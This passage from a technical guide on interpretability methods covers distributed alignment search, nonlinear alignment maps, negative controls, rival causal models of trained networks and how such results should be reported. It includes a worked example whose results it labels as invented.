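This is another reason to choose tasks with different slopes. If the tasks were x + 2 and x + 5, a direction that adds 3 to any answer, combined with an unused record of the task, would pass every swap. With x + 2 and 3x, no constant shift can reproduce the swap, because the two answers differ by 2x − 2 modulo 7, which has a different value for each of the seven queries.

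### Variables that no straight direction isolates

A linear search can also miss a task variable that the model does use. Suppose two coordinates at the site, a and b, are always −1 or 1. Coordinate a is 1 for even queries and −1 for odd ones, and the later layers need it to process the query. Those layers run task 1 when a and b have the same sign, and task 2 when the signs differ.

A task 1 base with query 4 has a = 1 and b = 1. A task 2 source with query 5 has a = −1 and b = 1. Copying b changes nothing, and copying both coordinates moves part of the query along with the task. No other direction in this plane succeeds on this pair. Copying b always works on pairs whose queries are both even or both odd. The linear search would therefore have a mediocre score on this network, even though the network has a task variable.

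A nonlinear map solves this by replacing b with the product ab, which is 1 for task 1 and −1 for task 2. Swapping the product gives ab = −1 while a stays at 1, so b becomes −1. The network then runs task 2 on an even query and outputs 5. This map needs only one multiplication, but more powerful maps can make the same swap succeed even when the network has no task variable.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this for maps that may be any reversible function of a layer's activations. For any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some such map makes the algorithm an exact abstraction of the network, for all interventions that use values from real inputs. The assumptions are:

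- The possible inputs are countable, as sequences of tokens are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on combinations that no input produces. In a network that implements the joint-code model, the activations differ for all 588 inputs, so a map can work like a lookup table and label each activation with its task and everything else about the input. A task swap then combines "task 2" with the remaining details of a task 1 input. No real input has that combination, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation, including one from which the network outputs 5. If the two-task network meets the proof's assumptions, an unrestricted search would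 find T whichever of the five models the network implements.

### Near-perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find such a map, which the existence theorem does not show. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the same sentence-completion task as in the GPT-2 experiments. The causal model has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They made the swaps in each model's middle layer, and their most powerful map was a reversible neural network with eight layers.

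With the eight-layer map, IIA reached 100% on randomly initialized models of every size, although only the two larger sizes learn the task during training. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn it around training step 3,000, but the eight-layer map gave near-perfect scores at every checkpoint, including the first. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training, and a linear map came close only on the fully trained model.

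Untrained models do not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover these results. The map must have learned to do part of the task itself. Consistent with this, IIA was low when the training and test sentences used different names, which suggests that the map had memorized facts about particular names.

Results for the hierarchical-equality task are less extreme. On an untrained network with 16 units per layer, the most powerful map scored just over 80%, against a do-nothing score of 50%. On the trained network, scores dropped at later layers with linear DAS but not with nonlinear maps. A powerful map can therefore hide where in the network a variable is easy to use, even when the network does have that variable.

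### Limiting the alignment map

Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way yet to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They suggest using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise making some trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Researchers who study probes have faced the same problem, and the paper lists their partial solutions: measuring how much a probe can memorize, plotting accuracy against complexity, and favoring probes with a short description.

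*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem as a stronger version of an old objection in philosophy, that almost any physical system could count as carrying out almost any computation. Philosophers had hoped to prevent this by requiring the right causal behaviour. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is represented. Both points favor stating the permitted maps as part of the hypothesis, before any search. A search can refute the claim that the network stores the task in a subspace of at most four dimensions, but it cannot refute the claim that some reversible map reveals the task, at least under the theorem's assumptions.

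A reasonable procedure for the two-task network is to start with linear maps, add complexity in small steps, and run every map on an untrained network too. A simple nonlinear map that scored 95% on the trained network would be interesting evidence that the search did not create the alignment, provided it scored near the do-nothing score on the untrained network rather than 95% there too.

### Negative controls

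The first control is to run the same search on an untrained network with the same architecture, using the same pairs, subspace size and number of random starts. The experimenter has to keep inputs that the untrained network gets wrong, since it gets nearly all of them wrong. Sutter and colleagues note that earlier studies found above-chance scores on random networks even with less powerful maps, so the trained network's score should be compared with the untrained network's score rather than with chance.

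This control may be too easy for a linear search to pass. In an untrained network, the layers after the site are random too, and they may contain no direction that switches between x + 2 and 3x. In that case, the search has no such direction to combine with an unused record of the task. A harder version randomizes only the layers up to the site and keeps the trained layers after it. In a similar test, Makelov and colleagues randomized one feed-forward layer inside a trained GPT-2, and the search still found a direction.

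The next control shuffles the task labels. In the two-task network, the experimenter randomly labels half of each task's 42 contexts "task 1" and the other half "task 2", then runs the search on swaps that follow these false labels. With base query 1 excluded, an intervention that does nothing and a swap of the real task variable should each match the false predictions half the time. A much higher score means the search can fit arbitrary labels.

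With so few contexts, the search could well have created the alignment. In 64 dimensions, one direction and a threshold can separate almost any two-way split of 84 points, unless the points have some special structure. The comparison with false labels should use contexts from the search itself, perhaps in new pairs. False labels on entirely new contexts are unpredictable, so any search would score near chance on them, and the control would not show whether the search can fit arbitrary labels.

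Swapping a random subspace of the same size tests whether the network changes its answer after almost any disturbance. A swap in a random k-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional vector moves the activation, on average, k/64 of the way along any given direction. This is 1.6% of the distance for k = 1, which would rarely change the task, and half the distance for k = 32, where random swaps may begin to succeed. A learned subspace with k = 1 should pass this control easily, so passing is weak evidence, but the control becomes more useful as k grows. The wrong-corner test in the steering experiments was stricter because it stayed within the plane of the task vectors.

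Testing on held-out contexts and queries can reveal a map that has memorized its training pairs, as the new names did for Pythia, but it does not reveal a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues tested their feed-forward direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and its effect persisted. The misleading direction in the three-unit example would also pass such a test, because it works on every input and is not overfitted.

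### Comparing patched activations with natural ones

A dormant pathway leaves different evidence, because the swap has to give some part of the network a value it does not have on ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such unnatural values are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. If the source is at (r, 0) and the base is at (0, r), copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (r, r), which is outside the disc at about 1.41r from the centre. The paper also tests three common methods on real models, including Boundless DAS, and finds that patched activations differed from natural ones more than two sets of natural activations differed from each other in every case.

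Many of these departures do no harm. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if the later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in a way that the experiment does not detect. Whether a departure matters also depends on what the experimenter wants to claim.

Both swaps in the three-unit network produce unnatural vectors, because on ordinary inputs h₁ always equals h₃ and h₂ is always zero. Swapping h₃ gives (−1, 0, 1), which breaks the equality. Swapping along the misleading direction gives (0, 1, −1), which breaks the equality and makes h₂ nonzero. The experimenter can distinguish the two swaps by restoring the unusual part to a natural value and running the later layers again. Setting h₁ to 1 in the first vector leaves the signal at 1. Setting h₂ to 0 in the second returns the signal to −1, which shows that the second swap depended on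 the unnatural value of h₂.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, automates part of this check. It fits a normal distribution to each component's ordinary activations and computes the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation a,

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix. In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The library flags activations with D above 2. It classifies a flagged activation as harmless if the patch's effect is less than 10% of the original difference in the model's output, and as pernicious otherwise.

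These defaults need adjusting for a task variable. In 64 dimensions, a typical natural activation has a D of about 8, so the threshold should be set from held-out natural activations. A single normal distribution also fits activations from two separate tasks badly. If the tasks lie at −1 and 1 along some direction, a vector at 0 is at the mean, although perhaps no input produces it. A successful task swap also always has a large effect, so the 10% rule would classify the swap of h₃ as pernicious.

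The two-task network allows a more direct comparison. If a swap puts the source's task 2 into a base with query 4, the patched vector should resemble the 42 vectors that the network produces for task 2 and query 4, one for each context. The experimenter can measure the distance from the patched vector to the nearest of these, and compare it with the usual distance from one of the 42 to its nearest neighbour.

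Grant and colleagues also add a loss term during the search to keep patched activations close to natural ones. In the Boundless DAS experiment on Alpaca, this reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy. A modified version of the loss term improved results on synthetic tasks when the test interventions differed from those in training.

Checking that activations look natural is useful only if the map is also restricted. In the joint-code example, the lookup-table map could translate "task 2 with query 4" into a vector almost identical to the one the network produces for that task and query. That vector would pass the comparison and give the right answer, even though the network has no separate task variable.

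### Networks with a known structure

Negative controls test whether the search finds variables that the network does not contain. The experimenter also needs a network known to contain a task variable, to check whether the search finds it.

One way to get such a network is to write the algorithm in RASP, a language for operations that transformers can perform, and compile it into transformer weights with Tracr. For the two-task example, the experimenter could compile a select-then-execute program, and a second program that computes both functions before choosing, as a control for the test on the unused solver. Compiled weights are quite different from trained ones, though, so a method that works on a compiled network may still fail on a trained one.

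The other option is interchange intervention training, which adjusts the network's weights until swaps at a chosen site give the predicted outputs. This guarantees a task variable at that site, but another copy of the task elsewhere in the network may also affect the output. The strict version therefore adds a penalty when the output changes after a swap at a location assigned to no variable. *InterpBench* (2024) uses this version to produce 85 transformers from Tracr programs and one more from a simplified circuit for GPT-2's name task. All 86 reached 100% on both IIA and the strict score, where the strict score is the share of swaps at unassigned locations that leave the output unchanged.

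The training often fails, so the control network needs its own checks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to extend the collection with 30 more programs. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks did not reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs, which left eight.

For the two-task network, the experimenter could train a four-layer transformer to store T along a known direction at the query's position after layer 2, with a fixed random rotation of the vector so that T cannot be read from any single neuron. Training should also include the test on the unused solver's output, because task swaps alone would not stop the network from computing both answers. Someone who does not know the direction should then run the search with the settings planned for the real network.

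Running the search on a network with a hand-built joint code is also a useful check. For example, the network could have 14 units, one for each combination of task and query, and answer according to the most active unit. Swapping along the average difference between the tasks moves only a seventh of the activity, so the base's unit falls from 1 to 0.86 and the unit for the other task and the same query rises from 0 to 0.14. The answer stays the same, as it should in a network with no separate task variable. If the search still reaches a high IIA on this network, a high IIA on the real network is not evidence against the joint-code model.

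If the search misses T in a control network that has passed its checks, the cause may be a coding error, too small a subspace, too few pairs or poor optimization. Until the experimenter finds the cause and fixes it, a low score on the real network is almost no evidence about whether it has a task variable. Finding T in the control is less decisive, because its designers trained it to respond correctly to the kind of swap that DAS performs, and an ordinary network may store the task less neatly. Even if the search finds T in ten out of ten control networks, its true success rate could be as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence.

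## Comparing rival hypotheses and stating the result

An alignment that passes these controls can still support the wrong causal model, because a rival model may pass them too. To decide between models, an experimenter has to search for each one's variables with equal care and then compare the models on pairs where they predict different outputs.

### Rules for a fair comparison

Experimenters should test all the models with the same subspace sizes, the same kind of map, and the same list of sites, which should include every place where any of the models would put a variable. A model with an unrestricted map would score higher than one limited to rotations whatever the network did, because such a map can fit almost any algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues proved. An experimenter who rewrites a model after seeing its failures should test the new version on new pairs.

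Equal effort matters because experimenters usually report their best run. Suppose two models are equally good, and their scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of 60 runs of one model will then score about 3 points higher, on average, than the best of three runs of the other.

Even with equal effort, an overall score can hide the evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses. Suppose the two-task network computes a slope and an intercept, and the test set has 1,000 swaps, none with a base query of 1. In 900 of them the source shows one of the two training tasks, and in 100 it shows 2x + 1. The select-then-execute model needs a rule for contexts that fit neither task, such as "choose task 1".

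| Source | Swaps | Select-then-execute correct | Context-statistics correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two training tasks | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2x + 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 100% |

The select-then-execute model is wrong on every pair that could distinguish it from its rival, so its score of 90% is not a near miss. Choosing task 2 would not help, because 2x + 1 equals x + 2 or 3x only when the query is 1.

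If models A and B make predictions for the same swaps and disagree on a share q of them, then

IIA of A − IIA of B = q × (a − b)

where a and b are their scores on the pairs where they disagree. With q = 0.1, the overall gap can never exceed 10 points. The verdict should therefore rest on a and b. If both are low, neither model is right.

When each causal model has its own subspace search, the training set should contain many pairs on which the models' predictions differ. If only 10% of the pairs are of this kind, gradient descent can reach 90% accuracy while neglecting them, and a low score on those pairs might then reflect a poor search. The experimenter should also score each subspace against every model's predictions. If swapping the subspace found for one model's variable produces the outputs a rival predicts, the result supports the rival.

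### Allowing for models with less structure

A causal model with few internal variables makes few predictions that an intervention could refute. The joint-code model, for example, predicts that copying the whole vector at the query's position after the last layer will make the network output the source's answer, but this happens in any network that solves the tasks.

Each variable added to a causal model adds another swap that can fail. If swapping the task and swapping the query each succeed 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, swapping both succeeds only about 90% of the time. A causal model with one variable would score 95% on the same network. The two-variable model scores lower because its test is harder, so the difference is no reason to prefer the simpler model.

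Often the simpler model is just the detailed model with some variables removed, so the two are compatible. For example, removing R1 and R2 from the compute-all-then-select model leaves a model with only T, so if the detailed model is an exact abstraction of the network, the simpler one must be too. In such cases the experimenter should start with the simpler model, test each additional variable against its own do-nothing score, and report the most detailed model whose variables all pass.

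When models conflict, the comparison should use interventions for which each model makes a prediction. Even if the joint-code model scores 100% on whole-vector swaps, a successful task swap still contradicts it.

### Four ways to check a price

In 2023, Wu and colleagues compared four causal models of how the language model Alpaca classifies a price. The prompt gives a lower and an upper limit, then an amount, and Alpaca should answer yes only if the amount lies between the limits. It answered correctly 85% of the time.

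The left-boundary model has one variable for whether the amount is above the lower limit. A fuller version adds a variable for whether the amount is below the upper limit. The mid-point model stores the middle of the price range and checks whether the amount is within half the range's width of that point. The bracket-identity model stores both limits as a single value.

Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS for each model at seven layers and at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. They used three random seeds and kept the best. They also measured a floor by replacing the learned rotation with a random one. The last column below rescales each score, with this floor as 0% and Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85 as 100%.

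| Causal model | Best IIA | Floor | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 | 114% |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 | 103% |
| Mid-point | 0.70 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 | 48% |

A score can exceed 100% because a swap sometimes corrects an answer that Alpaca would have got wrong. The raw gap between the boundary models and the others is 14 to 20 points, but their floors also differ by 10 points, so the contrast is larger than the raw gap.

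Wu and colleagues also considered where the scores were high. The boundary variables scored well in a few layers and positions and near zero elsewhere, while the other two models had middling scores almost everywhere. The left-boundary alignment also transferred to new limits: it scored 0.94 with the limits used to find it, 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, and 0.95 with limits of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. They report such transfer tests only for the boundary models.

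The choice of sites may have favored the boundary models. The limits come before the amount in the prompt, so Alpaca could store the mid-point or the bracket at earlier tokens, which the search did not cover. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence against those variables at the tested sites than against the two algorithms that use them.

A set of pairs for which the models predict different answers would have made the comparison more direct. Suppose the base has limits of 4.00 and 8.00 and an amount of 3.00, and the source has limits of 4.50 and 7.50 and an amount of 9.00. Both answers are no. Copying "above the lower limit" from the source should change the base's answer to yes. Copying the mid-point or the bracket should leave it at no. A swap that does nothing, or one that copies the finished answer, would also leave it at no. Wu and colleagues report averages over sampled pairs,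 without a separate score for pairs like this one.

The difference between 0.90 and 0.86 is no reason to prefer one boundary variable to two, because the left-boundary model is the two-boundary model with one variable removed. Wu and colleagues observe that aligning two variables is harder and lowers scores slightly.

### Rival counting programs

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to count. Each sequence shows between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens and then a trigger token, after which the network has to produce the same number of response tokens and an end token. They compared three programs that solve this task:

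- Up-Down keeps one count, which goes up with each demonstration token and down with each response. It also records which phase the sequence is in.
- Up-Up keeps separate counts of demonstrations and responses and stops when they are equal.
- The context-distributed program keeps no running count. At every step it gives each earlier token a value of 1 or −1 and adds up the values again.

Interventions can distinguish the first two hypotheses, Up-Down and Up-Up. Suppose the base contains four demonstration tokens, the trigger and one response, so three responses remain. The source contains two demonstration tokens so far. Copying Up-Down's count from the source into the base should leave two responses. Copying Up-Up's demonstration count should leave one, and copying its response count should leave four.

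The recurrent networks in the study read one token at a time and store all information from earlier tokens in a single state vector, so all the variables were tested at the same site. For each variable, Grant and colleagues tried subspaces of 16 and 64 dimensions and kept whichever worked better. They counted a swap as successful only if the network produced every remaining response token and the end token correctly. The scores below are for the GRU, one type of recurrent network, on the version of the task that uses different tokens for demonstrations and responses.

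| Program | Variable | IIA with a rotation | IIA with a looser linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | Count | 0.946 | 0.991 |
| Up-Down | Phase | 0.937 | 0.988 |
| Up-Up | Demonstration count | 0.481 | 0.917 |
| Up-Up | Response count | 0.417 | 0.922 |

With a rotation, Up-Down scores much higher than Up-Up. Both programs score above 0.9 with the looser map, which can assign variables to directions that are not perpendicular. Grant and colleagues conclude that IIA with this map is less useful for identifying the program. They suggest that both programs fit because Up-Down's count is the difference between Up-Up's two counts. This explains how a network that stores two counts could fit Up-Down, but not how a network that stores only the difference could fit Up-Up, because a difference of 2 could come from 5 − 3 or 3 − 1. The network's state probably holds further information that the looser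 map can use.

Even with the looser map, a fourth program, which measures progress as a fraction of the total, reached only 72% on these networks, so the map was restrictive enough to rule out this rival but not the other. The choice of map mattered even more in a version of the task that used one token for both demonstrations and responses. In the GRUs, no variable of either program scored above about 0.40 with a rotation, but all of them scored above 0.97 with the looser map.

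In two-layer transformers, the Up-Down program's count scored 0.13, lower than the 0.80 for the context-distributed program's token value. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Grant and colleagues tested the count after the first layer and the token value at the input embeddings, where a swap is close to changing the token itself.

A simpler test gave more decisive evidence. They replaced the whole vector at the latest position after the first layer with one from another sequence. If that vector held the running count, the network should have continued from the other sequence's count, but in 96% of trials it continued as if nothing had changed. They also prove that a transformer needs another attention layer for each step of a running count, because a position can only update a count that an earlier layer has already computed. Two layers are therefore too few to count to 20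 this way. The proof doesn't rule out that the first layer computes the total afresh at each position, but the result of the vector replacement makes that unlikely.

### One mechanism or three

*Mixing Mechanisms* tests how language models answer questions about lists of pairs, such as who loves what. Suppose the base input lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, followed by the question of what Tim loves. Earlier research suggested that the model finds the position of the relevant pair and then reads the answer from there. The paper adds two candidate mechanisms. The lexical mechanism finds the item paired with the name in the question, and the reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer word itself.

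The source reorders the list so that Ann comes second and loves pie, and it asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the whole vector at the last token into the base, in the last layer before the network retrieves the answer. If the vector carries a position, the model should answer jam, the second item in the base. If it carries a name, the model should answer ale, which belongs to Ann in the base, and if it carries a pointer, the model should answer pie. If the swap has no effect, the answer should still be tea. The researchers tested all three mechanisms with the same swap, so none benefited from a better search.

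In lists of 20 pairs or groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Earlier studies that supported the positional mechanism had often used lists of two or three groups, which have hardly any middle, so they did not include the inputs on which the mechanism fails.

The researchers then wrote a combined causal model. It gives item i the score

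Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · 1[i = l] + w_ref · 1[i = r]

where p, l and r are the places in the list to which the three mechanisms point. The positional term is a bell curve around p, whose width σ depends on p. The other two terms each favor a single item, with weights that depend on its place. The researchers ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, averaged the network's predictions for each combination, and fitted the weights on 70% of them. Half of the rest served as a test set.

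The scores below are Jensen–Shannon similarities, which compare whole distributions and run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical predictions. They come from Gemma-2-2b-it on one task, in which each group in the list has three items and the question can ask for any of the three.

| Causal model | Question about first item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
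| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as a single item | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every item equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

In the main comparison, the combined model averages 0.95 and the older position-only model averages 0.44, but the two differ in more than their mechanisms. The older model puts all its probability on one item and has no fitted weights, so it scores very poorly whenever the network spreads its predictions, and can even score below a uniform guess. A position-only model with a fitted bell curve averages about 0.76 and is the fairer baseline for judging whether the other mechanisms are needed. Adding them still raises the average by 0.19. Removing one mechanism at a time shows that the reflexive mechanism matters for questions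 about the first item and the lexical mechanism for questions about the third.

The reflexive mechanism's prediction, pie, was also the source's answer, so the network could have produced it by copying. To rule this out, the researchers built further sources whose answer, such as cod, did not appear in the base. Copying should produce cod, while a pointer to cod would have nothing to point to. The network did not answer cod at the tested layer, but it did one layer later. The later result also rules out a general tendency not to name items missing from the list.

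### When several models pass every test

More than one model can still fit the results when the rules are equal and the pairs are well chosen. Wu and colleagues accept that a perfect IIA would identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that the data and assumptions allow only one explanation.

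In their small XOR network, they found a total of 159 perfect alignments for the two algorithms they tested, counting only alignments not contained in a larger one. They then repeated the search on networks with two hidden layers of two to five units each, trained from different random starts. Among networks with at least one perfect alignment, the median number rose from 8 at the smallest size to 3,700 at the largest. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Starting from the network instead of the algorithm did not give a unique explanation either. In the original XOR network, 85 subnetworks computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 possible interpretations each.

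The logic-gate tasks that Méloux and colleagues used make it unusually easy for a wrong alignment to pass, because two binary inputs give only 4 possible inputs and 16 ordered pairs, each with a yes-or-no output. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the reduction was no longer significant beyond four gates. The two-task network has 588 inputs and seven possible answers, which makes each test stricter, but it also has far more subspaces to search. Méloux and colleagues tested groups of neurons in small feed-forward networks, so their counts of explanations do not carry over to DAS on transformers.

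Some of this multiplicity is harmless. If the residual stream carries T unchanged from layer 2 to layer 3, a swap at either layer succeeds, and the two alignments describe the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "alignment class" for a set of alignments that lead to the same interpretation. The problem is more serious when the alignments support different algorithms.

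One response Méloux and colleagues discuss is that a pragmatic researcher may not need a unique explanation, as long as the one they have predicts the network's behaviour and helps to control it. That is enough for someone who only wants to switch the network from one task to another, but not for showing that the unselected solver stays idle, because that claim is either true or false of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise argues that anyone who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

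Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in the XOR experiments more than one explanation remained after applying this criterion. *The Dead Salmons* describes a case where simplicity cannot select one explanation, because a symmetry of the network swaps the two simplest. Stricter criteria seem more useful. They could require a causal model to account for the components it leaves out as well as those it uses, and to pass several kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues also consider the possibility that a unique explanation is unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make identical predictions.

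The practical course for the select-then-execute claim is to report every causal model that the tests haven't ruled out, and to name an intervention that would distinguish between them if there is one.

### A worked verdict with invented results

Suppose an experimenter fixes the five models in advance and trains the four-layer, two-task network on contexts with one or two demonstrations. The experimenter runs the same search for every variable, using five sites, subspaces of 1, 2, 4 and 8 dimensions, and three seeds. The experimenter also swaps the whole vector at each site, which is the natural test for the joint-code model, then chooses the best run on one held-out set and scores it on another. All the results below are invented.

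| Test | Invented result | Model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | All 588 correct | None |
| Task swap, 1,000 pairs with four different possible answers | 96% give the source's task applied to the base's query | Joint-code |
| Source shows a new line such as 2x + 1, 300 pairs | 14% give the new line's answer | Context-statistics |
| Source shows only 1 → 3, base query 4 | 6 with probability 0.51, 5 with 0.45 | Any model in which T has only two values |
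| Solver 2's output copied from task 1 sources into task 2 bases, 600 pairs | 89% give f2 of the source's query | Select-then-execute |
| The same copy into task 1 bases, 600 pairs | 97% keep the base's answer | None (control) |

The results count against the joint-code model, even though it scores perfectly on whole-vector swaps after layer 4. Swapping only a two-dimensional subspace at the query's position after layer 2 successfully swaps the task, while doing nothing and copying everything both score 0% on these pairs. The same search for a subspace reaches only 16% on a network with a hand-built joint code. Some part of the trained network therefore represents the task separately from the query.

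For the new lines, the experimenter runs a separate search for the context-statistics model, with new lines among the training sources. The model scores 14% on held-out lines, which is what random digits would give. Without any swap, the network also answers only 15% of queries on new lines correctly, so it does not seem to calculate slopes.

The ambiguous source distinguishes selection from mixing. The output distribution diverges by 0.04 from an even mixture and by 0.67 from "choose task 1". This distribution comes from a single input, so it can't be an average over confident choices that differ between inputs. The result is consistent with both the weighted mixture and a three-valued T that includes an "undecided" value.

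A select-then-execute model with a three-valued T would have passed every earlier test, but the unused solver's output rules it out. On task 1 inputs, the chosen site holds an answer from solver 2 that the network does not use. Copying it into a task 2 base changes the output to match in 89% of pairs (95% interval about 86% to 91%, if the pairs are independent). The experimenter excluded source queries of 1 and pairs with matching queries, so a match could not have come from a copy that had no effect or from one that carried over the source's finished answer. The control shows that the copy did not transfer the general query or the task.

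The experimenter can then claim roughly this: "In this network, on contexts from the two training tasks, a two-dimensional subspace at the query's position after layer 2 determines how much each task contributes to the answer. The network computes task 2's answer even when the context calls for task 1. The results fit both a weighted mixture and a compute-all-then-select model with an 'undecided' value." The experimenter should add that solver 1 still needs the same test, and that the conclusion about solver 2 depends on the site coming after the components that compute f2. Distinguishing the two models would require a network trained on noisy demonstrations.

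If the copied output had not followed f2, the select-then-execute model with a three-valued T would have remained viable, along with the two models that run both solvers.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge a comparison of this kind only if the report includes:

- the equations or code for every causal model, and whether the experimenter wrote each one before or after seeing any swaps
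- the network's architecture, its training data, its accuracy, and how many separately trained networks the experimenter tested
- the sites, subspace sizes, kind of map, number of seeds and training pairs for each model, including searches that failed
- how many runs the experimenter chose the reported result from, and which pairs decided the choice
- the rule for drawing pairs, the inputs it excluded, and what the held-out pairs had in common with the training pairs
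- the do-nothing and copy-everything scores for each set of pairs, and the results of the same search on control networks
- the share of pairs on which each two models disagree, with both models' scores on those pairs, the number of pairs and an interval
- scores for each ordered pair of tasks, and full output distributions wherever the context leaves the task open
- the variables that no intervention tested
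- every model that survives, and the experiment that would separate them.
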